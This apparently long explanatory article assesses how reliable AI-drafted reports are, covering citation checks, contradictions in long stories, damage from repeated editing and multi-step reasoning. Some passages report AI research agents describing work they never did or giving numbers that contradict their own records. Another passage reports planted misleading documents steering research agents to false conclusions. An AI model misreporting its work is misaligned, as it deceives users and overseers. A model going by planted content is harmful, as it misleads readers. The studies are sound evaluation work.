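These counts mostly leave out sentences without a source. *OpenBioRQ* and DRBench check whether each citation supports its claim, and HalluHard's judge considers only claims with a reference. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 120 of them with real citations, and 15.9% of those citations don't support their claims. The report's citation accuracy is 84%, but only about 101 of its 200 claims have a source that supports them. An agent could even raise its citation accuracy by leaving out doubtful references.

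A sentence can pass every check of its citation and still be false, as with the film *Kick*. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, created 5,933 credible-looking documents containing false information and introduced them into research agents' work. They tested Gemini Deep Research, as well as DeerFlow and WebThinker with three language models each. Agents could endorse the false conclusion in their reports, even though models asked to verify the documents consistently classed them as misleading. Safeguards before and after the research reduced the problem but did not remove it. Because the researchers planted the documents, the experiment shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often agents will meet such pages on the open web.

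### What to expect in an ordinary article

Most articles don't involve doctoral-level questions, and in 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a test closer to everyday use. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports how leading chatbots answered the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers assessed the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

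Full Fact found that the chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and that none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about some of the sensitive topics. But chatbots gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. These errors may well come from a genuine source, such as an official page that was correct last year or is correct in England. The exercise included only 22 questions, all for a British public, so it is better evidence of what kinds of error to expect than of how many.

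Error rates on familiar subjects can be very low. Fan and colleagues cite an August 2025 result in which GPT-5 models, without web search, made unsupported claims only about 1% of the time on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On HalluHard's research questions, also without search, 87.3% of GPT-5's claims failed even with reasoning switched on. Half of those questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the model had to supply a reference from memory for every claim. HalluHard also counts a true claim as a failure if its reference is wrong. LongFact's usual checking method is more lenient in one respect, because it relies only on short search-engine extracts and can accept a false claim when an extract is ambiguous.

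Published scores also tend to show models at their best. Artificial Analysis tested most of the leading models at their highest reasoning settings, which are expensive. On the company's general ability index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at the highest setting and 35 at the lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task. Someone drafting an article on a cheap or default setting may get a less reliable text than the rankings suggest, although that index covers much more than facts.

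A topic's obscurity seems to matter more than its field. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models often identified the invented works as unfamiliar and abstained. They were more likely to guess about the obscure real ones, perhaps because their training data contained a few traces of those works.

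An article about a well-known company contains both familiar facts, such as its founders' names, and obscure ones, such as the terms of an early loan. An average error rate for the whole article would not show whether the error rate differs between the two. The editor is also least likely to already know the obscure facts.

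## Do errors build up as a text gets longer or is revised again and again?

People who say that errors build up in a long text may mean any of three things. A longer text may contain more errors because it makes more claims. A larger share of the claims may be wrong in its later passages than in its earlier ones. Or one error may cause others, as when a wrong founding year leads to a wrong anniversary.

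Splitting a long draft into several short ones reduces errors only if accuracy falls towards the end of a text or if errors spread within it. If every claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, wherever it stands, a draft with 400 claims contains eight errors on average, and four drafts with 100 claims each also contain eight in total.

A model that revises a document can also damage passages that were correct, and this can happen again in every further round of revision.

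### Contradictions in long stories

Stories are convenient for studying errors over thousands of words because readers can find contradictions in them without any outside source. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini then looked for contradictions and quoted both passages for each one. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

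| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o averaged the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Counting contradictions per story therefore makes a model that writes very little look more consistent than it is.

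The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to a story's length, so the rate per page stayed about the same. The number could have risen faster than length, because a contradiction involves two statements, and a story twice as long has about four times as many pairs of statements that could contradict each other.

For six of the seven kinds of contradiction with published averages, the contradicting passage came 34% to 49% of the way through the story, so the contradictions didn't cluster at the end either. The fact that passage contradicted usually came between 20% and 24%. The gap between the two was widest for geographical contradictions, at 31% of the story's length, and narrowest for slips in narrative perspective, at about 5%.

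The real numbers are probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the contradictions in a test with 1,000 planted ones. Two professional web novelists found only 17%, though they read 200 stories in two days and were paid a dollar a story.

In this study the models largely decided how long their stories were, so the long and short ones may have differed in other ways too. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each model the same 20 prompts three times, with a minimum length of 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words, and used the same checker. The figures below are contradictions per 10,000 words when the model wrote without extra help.

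| Model | At least 3,000 words | At least 6,000 words | At least 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

None of the three models' contradiction rates rose with every increase in length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst at the shortest length, and the other two did worst at middle lengths. With only 20 stories at each length, these figures depend on a handful of contradictions, and Qwen's 0.17 comes from a single one. The researchers still regard length as a general risk. When they had the models write one scene at a time and check each scene before going on, the rates fell at every length except where they were already zero.

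Both studies measure only whether a story agrees with itself. A report that gave the same wrong founding year on every page would pass.

### Accuracy towards the end of a text

The evidence that later passages are worse comes mostly from small, older models. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The longest summaries were about 30% as long as the original. The researchers split each summary into atomic claims, and a program scored how well the article supported each one, from 0 to 1.

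Llama's long summaries of the longest articles, divided into fifths from beginning to end, scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Two of the other models also did worst at the end, and the drop was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral was the exception and often did worst at the beginning. Llama showed the same decline on scientific articles, medical papers and government reports.

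One possible explanation is that the end of any summary holds minor details, which are easier to get wrong. To test this, the researchers scored human-written summaries of news articles. The scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while those for Llama's summaries of similar articles kept falling. Another possible explanation is that a model relies more and more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source. Attention weights did shift towards the model's own text in most of the models, but not in Mistral, and this is only a correlation across four models.

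The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. The program compared each claim with one piece of the article at a time, so a closing sentence that drew on several passages could get a low score even if the article supported it.

Summarising in pieces nearly removed the problem. When Llama summarised an article in chunks and then merged the results, the gap in faithfulness between the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0 on a 100-point scale, and the last fifth's score rose from 64 to 75. Another method, which adjusts how strongly the source influences each word, raised the scores of the first four fifths but left the last at 64. An overall faithfulness score would have shown an improvement there, even though the ending was still weak.

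Asking for several facts at once can also lower accuracy, even in a short text. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters 3,000 factual questions, both individually and with the five questions on each topic combined into one request. Almost every model got more facts right when it answered the questions separately. For most models, about three quarters of the facts had the same result both ways. Most of the others were right in the short answer and wrong in the long one.

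A model can therefore answer a question correctly in a chat and still get the same fact wrong in an article. So scores on short questions, such as those from AA-Omniscience, may overstate a model's accuracy in long drafts, at least if larger models behave the same way.

Within the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Part of that drop may be because the later questions were harder, since a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, which tend to open with the best-known facts.

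### Does one error cause others?

In the same experiment, models got the next fact right 24% of the time after getting three wrong in a row, and 57% of the time after getting four right in a row. This difference may only reflect how easy each topic was, rather than errors causing more errors, because half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Their benchmark, SALT, uses tasks in which each item has exactly one correct long answer, so a program can mark every item without a human or a language model. The tasks include multiplying two matrices, listing all the colours in a passage in order, and writing the complement of a string of DNA letters by swapping A with T and C with G. The main results cover six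 tasks with about 55,000 items and more than 50 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Models were more accurate early in an answer than late, and their accuracy depended strongly on how many errors they had already made. Answers that started without errors usually stayed correct, but once 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right. The pattern was weaker for predicting the output of computer programs and stronger for one of the matrix tasks. Reasoning models made far fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell once they had made some.

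These figures pool many models and problems, so they have the same weakness as the runs of wrong answers. A hard problem or a weak model produces errors both early and late, even if the early errors don't affect the later ones.

To separate the two, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own partial answers on the DNA task, where each letter of the answer depends on just one letter of the question. They replaced some right letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with right ones, and had the model write a later letter again. The correct choice for that later letter stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the edits. About 4,900 of the roughly 51,000 trials used the unedited answer for comparison.

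On average, correcting another 10% of all the earlier letters raised the chance of a correct next letter by about 3.7 percentage points. Doing the same to only the last ten letters raised it by about 1.9 points. Each figure is adjusted for the other, so the correctness of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of its latest part. Edits that added errors lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 21 points on average, while edits that removed errors raised it by 8.

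After allowing for earlier errors, accuracy still fell by 43 points as the answer grew, and 95% of that fall had happened by the 67th letter. This is a statistical estimate, since the researchers didn't vary length independently. Even when the answer so far was perfect, the estimated chance of a correct next letter fell from 92% at the start to at most 23% in the longest answers.

A DNA string is very different from an article, however. Its four letters repeat so often that a model can easily lose its place. The program checks each letter by position, so one omitted letter can make nearly every later letter count as wrong. Correct earlier letters may help mainly by showing the model where it is in the string. The claims in an article instead affect each other through their content, and many don't affect each other at all. A wrong founding year can lead to a wrong anniversary date, but it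 has little bearing on last year's revenue.

The experiment therefore proves that a model's own errors can cause later ones, without showing how often this happens in ordinary prose.

### Two hundred claims with errors that spread

In the earlier example of 200 claims, grouping the errors left the expected number at 4 and raised the chance of a flawless draft. If errors cause new errors, the expected number rises, but the chance of a flawless draft stays at 1.8%, because a first error has to occur before it can cause others.

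Suppose each error directly causes r further errors on average, and those can cause more in turn. The expected total is then

4 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 4/(1 − r)

| Further errors that each error causes (r) | Expected errors in the draft | Left if the editor catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.2 |

The formula slightly overstates the total because an error near the end has little text after it to affect. The value of r should be high for a chronology or a chain of calculations and near zero for a list of unrelated facts.

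The spread of errors also changes the editor's task. A founding year of 1987 and a thirtieth anniversary in 2017 are consistent, so reading the draft closely won't reveal that both are wrong. An editor who looks up the founding year and corrects it to 1978 creates a contradiction unless they also find the anniversary. But an editor who knows that errors spread can search for dependent errors whenever they find one, and may catch more than 60%.

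### Confidence as a guide to errors

Checking would be much easier if a model's confidence were lower for the items it got wrong, because an editor could then look up only the doubtful ones. The probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens are a measure of confidence, and Amit and colleagues tested how well this measure works.

The score measures how often a randomly chosen right item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. When both items came from the same answer, many models scored between 45% and 70%. Confidence was better at predicting whether a whole line, such as a row of a matrix, was right than whether a single item was. Asking the models to state their confidence in words worked worse than using the probabilities.

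Reasoning reduced the number of errors but made this problem worse. The researchers compared pairs of models with the same design and size, only one of which reasoned, either because it was trained to or because the prompt asked it to. On average, the reasoning model's accuracy was 78% higher than the other model's, but its score for telling right items from wrong ones was 23% lower.

The reasoning models' confidence seemed to improve by another measure, the gap between their average confidence and their average accuracy. The gap narrowed, but according to a statistical analysis, this was because the models were right more often. The two measures can give different results because a model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has no gap, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

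Li, Guo and colleagues are more hopeful. In two Qwen models, they found that passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher average uncertainty than the text as a whole, and they suggest using high uncertainty to trigger a check. The two results are compatible, because wrong passages can be more uncertain on average even if many of them are no more uncertain than correct ones. High uncertainty is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but checking only the uncertain claims would miss many errors.

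### Rewriting the same document many times

An editor who dislikes part of a draft often sends the draft back to the model with an instruction, and the model may return a complete new version. It is hard to test what this does to the rest of the document because there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville solved this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026) by using pairs of edits that cancel out, so that the result could be compared with the original.

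In one example, the document is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The researchers first tell the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage by comparing the final version with the first. When an edit would normally destroy information, such as the original order of sections, they also tell the model to record that information in a separate file.

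The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, programming, crystallography, music notation, recipes and fiction. It has 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten pairs of edits. In the main experiment, 19 models each carried out ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it didn't need. Every edit took place in a new session, so the model had no memory of the earlier ones.

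The researchers wrote a scoring program for each field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
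| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about half. A short trial would have predicted these results poorly, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but finished 16 points apart.

Errors accumulated with repeated editing, but the damage slowed over time. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, but if every round trip had destroyed the same proportion as the first, GPT 5.4 would have finished with a score of about 56% instead of 71.5%. In a longer run of 100 edits, its score fell below 60%, with most of the loss in the first half.

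Repetition explains part of this slowdown. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the models repeated some pairs. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 scored 87% after ten round trips with the same pair of edits, compared with 67% when the pairs varied. New kinds of edit caused errors that earlier ones had not. An editor who asks the model to restructure a document, then reformat it, then merge sections is closer to the varied case.

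Some of the damage clearly led to more. In the lowest-scoring round trips, 8% of the edits had become impossible to carry out, generally because earlier errors had removed the material they referred to.

### Rare, large failures

In individual runs, a model would return the document almost intact several times and then lose a large part of it in a single round trip. The loss looks gradual only when the runs are averaged. The researchers counted any round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points as a critical failure, and these failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model.

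Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55%. Judging by the published averages, the Gemini runs with a critical failure lost about 50 points to such failures, while the other 62% lost none. Few documents therefore had close to the average amount of damage. An editor could revise several articles without trouble, conclude that the method was safe and then lose a third of the next one. In 14% of GPT 5.4's runs, a critical failure occurred in the first round trip.

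The type of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. An editor may notice that a document has become much shorter, but will find it harder to spot a changed amount in a ledger of the usual length.

Programming was the only field where most models did well, and 17 of the 19 kept Python files practically intact. A model counted as ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate test of single round trips, GPT 5.2 damaged natural prose more than documents with repetitive structure. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were somewhat riskier than local changes to wording. These differences were small,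 but they are unfavourable for articles and reports.

Longer documents lost a larger share of their content. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. The difference had been only 7 points after two edits. This experiment covered five kinds of list-like document, such as calendars and playlists. Length lowered accuracy per item in these documents, while the rate of contradictions in the stories stayed roughly level. One likely reason is that the models had to reproduce existing material exactly, whereas a model writing a story can avoid a detail it has lost track of.

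Irrelevant material did harm too. Without the extra documents, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

### Would better tools or newer models prevent this?

Four GPT models all did worse, by about 6 points on average, when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The tools were expected to reduce damage by letting a model change one line without writing out the whole document again. GPT 5.2 had the smallest loss, from 66.1% to 63.4%, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

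The way the models used the tools partly explains this result. They often wrote out whole files anyway, and they had to process two to five times as much text. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%, so newer models may benefit more. The researchers describe their set-up as basic and say a better one might give different results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current products built for editing documents, particularly those that show each proposed change separately.

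The round trips are also artificial. People rarely ask a model to convert a document into another form and back ten times without checking the result in between. Many ordinary editing requests are smaller, such as shortening one paragraph, and an editor might notice a serious failure before going on. The test also leaves out edits that can't be undone, such as rewriting a passage in a different style, though these are common when editing articles.

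Other features of the test make the models look better than they are. A check that itself used GPT 5.4 found that the model carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. The final score also doesn't measure the quality of the intermediate version, so a poor edit that the model could easily undo still earned full marks.

Even so, the results after a single round trip are relevant to ordinary editing. The best three models lost 3% to 6% of the content in those two edits. If that meant the same share of claims, an article with 200 claims would have 6 to 12 of them damaged or missing, which is more than the four errors in the original example. The comparison is rough, since the scores don't count claims and most of the loss falls on a few documents. Still, an editor who has checked a draft shouldn't assume that the checked passages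 are still right after the model has rewritten it, and would have to compare the two versions or check the facts after the last rewrite.

Models have improved quickly but unevenly on this test. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and OpenAI's o1, released the next month, scored 48.1%. GPT 5 scored about the same in August 2025, at 48.3%. GPT 5.4 then reached 71.5% in March 2026.

All 19 models are older than today's leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 25% loss reflects what models could do in early 2026. If models keep improving at the recent pace, newer ones should lose considerably less. But the remaining failures would be harder to guard against, because an editor would see more clean revisions before coming across a bad one.

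## Do limits in multi-step reasoning still matter?

Writing a report also involves calculating, comparing and drawing conclusions, and each takes several steps that depend on one another. In 2024 and 2025, researchers disagreed about whether language models could reason through many steps at all.

Two papers by researchers at Apple made the best-known case that language models couldn't do multi-step reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Models then got fewer of them right, which suggested that they relied on having seen similar problems before. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models solved the small puzzles and failed completely on the large ones. Critics blamed the test, because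 the longest solutions were too long for a model to write out and some of the other puzzles had no solution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argued that the models had the right plan but made mistakes in carrying it out, since they had followed it for many moves before going wrong.

Mathematical results from 2026 show that language models can now reason through many steps, since one invalid step can make a long proof worthless. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need for certain logic problems. OpenAI published its models' work on it together with results on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, along with its generalized form. A computer has checked that proof line by line, but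 no person yet understands it. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes how mathematicians are trying to extract a readable version.

But these results don't show how reliable a model is on an ordinary task. A laboratory can let its strongest model attempt a proof many times and publish the attempt that passes the check, whereas someone who asks for a draft usually gets one attempt.

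### Easy questions, asked again and again

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this kind of reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in 136 families of four versions of much the same question. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered every question six times, without tools. From the results, the researchers calculated how each model would do on 16 tries at a family, four for each version.

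| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Right at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |

The top twelve models all scored at least 99.3% when one success was enough, a very lenient standard that a model can meet even if it always fails three of the four versions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. Their figures only partly support this. On average, about half of the shortfall on 16 tries came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and asking those questions again would not have produced a right answer.

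The failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, and each of the top twelve models scored higher than that on a single try across all the versions.

Most of the remaining weakness involves pictures, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models were right on all 16 tries 83% to 97% of the time. So someone drafting plain prose with one of these models can expect fewer such errors than the overall scores suggest, unless the model also has to read charts or scanned tables.

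Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot in a draft. Of the wrong answers, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8%, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, which is close to the weakness that *GSM-Symbolic* was meant to expose. The smallest models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

Scores can also depend on how much time a model has to reason. With little time, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score hardly changed.

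### How small error rates add up

If a task has t steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of success is pᵗ. With 100 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps after which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

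Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it handle tasks ten times as long, though the improvement looks small on a test with short questions. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can make progress seem slower than it is.

The formula could also explain why models seem to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy on every move, regardless of the tower's size, would solve a tower of 7 discs 88% of the time, one of 10 discs 36% of the time and one of 12 discs less than 2% of the time.

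But the formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and independent of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. These assumptions don't generally hold. In Humanity's First Exam, raising GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy to the 16th power gives 70%, far below its actual 92.4%, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions rather than spread randomly.

Checking changes the result even more. Suppose that a check catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends the model back to redo whatever it catches. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance that a wrong step survives is then about 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed 90% of the time instead of 37%. If the check catches every wrong step, mistakes only add time. This is the great advantage of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A model can replace any step that fails,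 and the finished proof will be valid even if most attempts were not.

Backtracking also helps when the mistake was made many steps earlier. A model may find at step 60 that its choice at step 20 doesn't work, and restart from step 20. The formula would count this as a failed task.

Even a perfect check covers only what the author has written formally, so somebody still has to compare that with the version in words. Torres points to an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication in which the Lean version doesn't fully match the theorem stated in words.

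### Long tasks with the plan supplied

To test execution separately from planning and knowledge, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside facts or decisions. When they answered without reasoning first, most models almost always got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best of the seven smaller models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

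The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. This was true even of much larger models that were almost perfect with a clean history. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they worked out each turn afresh without referring back to their earlier totals. That may also be why the result differs from the one on SALT, where even reasoning models did worse after errors within the same long answer.

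Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than analysing evidence, so the results are weak evidence of the quality of a current model's argument. But they make it implausible that length alone makes models fail.

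METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses more realistic tasks and measures their length by how long they take people. According to Sinha and colleagues, the length of software task that leading models could complete in half of their attempts was doubling every seven months in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

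### A wrong percentage that reaches the conclusion

A report rarely contains 100 steps in a row, but these limits can matter even with four. Suppose a study finds that a tutoring programme cut a district's school dropout rate from 20% to 15%. That is a fall of 5 percentage points, or 25%, but an early section of the draft reports it as a fall of 5%.

In a later section, the model estimates what the programme would achieve in a region with 40,000 pupils and the same 20% dropout rate. At £200 per pupil, the programme would cost £8 million. The model calculates 5% of 20%, which is 1 percentage point, and bases the rest of the estimate on that figure.

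| | Correct | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the dropout rate | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Pupils kept in school | 2,000 | 400 |
| Cost for each of them | £4,000 | £20,000 |

The conclusion compares this with a mentoring programme that costs £10,000 for each pupil it keeps in school, and recommends mentoring. On the correct figures, tutoring costs less than half as much.

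All the arithmetic after the first mistake is correct, so a model that checked its sums by running code would confirm them. An editor who looks up the study may subtract 15 from 20, get 5 and move on. If the editor notices the mistake and changes "5%" to "5 percentage points", the conclusion still recommends the wrong programme until somebody redoes the calculation from the original rates.

A leading model rarely makes such an elementary mistake by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 tries in 98.3% of the mathematics and rule-following families in Humanity's First Exam. But a model may copy the wrong wording from a press release, which better arithmetic wouldn't prevent.

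### Work that nobody can check automatically

Unlike the dropout calculation, many of the judgments in a report have no right answer, or at least none that a program could confirm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. As Newsroom America explains, this works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

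Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by their own project, CRUX. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes how the researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

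Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, reports that the system used Claude Opus 4.8 and received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a plausible review of the literature. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. Backtracking lets a model recover from a bad step in a long proof, but this system had no reliable signal that it should backtrack.

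Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders may have favoured their own approach to the question. Newer models have come out since. Some experts quoted in the article think tighter controls around the model would solve part of the problem.

A larger test, described in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), points the same way. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, a paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Some of these failures weren't matters of judgment, since anyone with the records can check the numbers, but that helps only if the process includes such a check.

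METR's results bear more directly on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other evidence makes the gap look less clear-cut. Torres describes an experiment with 936 AI agents in which people compared the agents' studies with recent human papers, without knowing which were which. They rated the agents' work higher for rigour and measured claims, but lower for novelty and significance. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, adds that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Careful wording of this kind is an important part of judgment. However, nearly all of the agents' work concerned small language models, and they could check every result by running code.

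Agents don't always do well when their work can be checked, either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on its own research work. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models), where programmers can usually test the code.

Judgment may also be easier to train than the gap suggests. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields with competing theories, where interpretation depends on context, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings came close to matching the consistency of human peer reviewers.

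### When the studies disagree

This problem arises whenever an article's sources conflict. Suppose two studies measured the tutoring programme's effect on dropout rates. A small study found a fall of 8 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 4. A large one found a fall of 1 point, with a standard error of 1.

A common method weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error. The small study then has a weight of 1/16 and the large study a weight of 1, so the combined estimate is (8/16 + 1)/(1/16 + 1), or about 1.4 points. A simple average gives 4.5. If the writer leaves out the large study because it covered older pupils, the estimate is 8.

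A program can confirm that the draft quotes both studies correctly and that the arithmetic is right, but not whether the pupils' ages are a good reason to leave a study out. That depends on how tutoring works and what other studies have found, and specialists may disagree. The weighted method doesn't settle the question either, since it assumes the two studies measure effects similar enough to combine.

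A draft might say that tutoring lowers the dropout rate by 8 percentage points and cite a small study, without mentioning a larger one that found a drop of 1 point. An editor who checks the citation will see that it supports the sentence, but won't learn about the larger study.

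## Can a human editor catch the errors in a finished draft?

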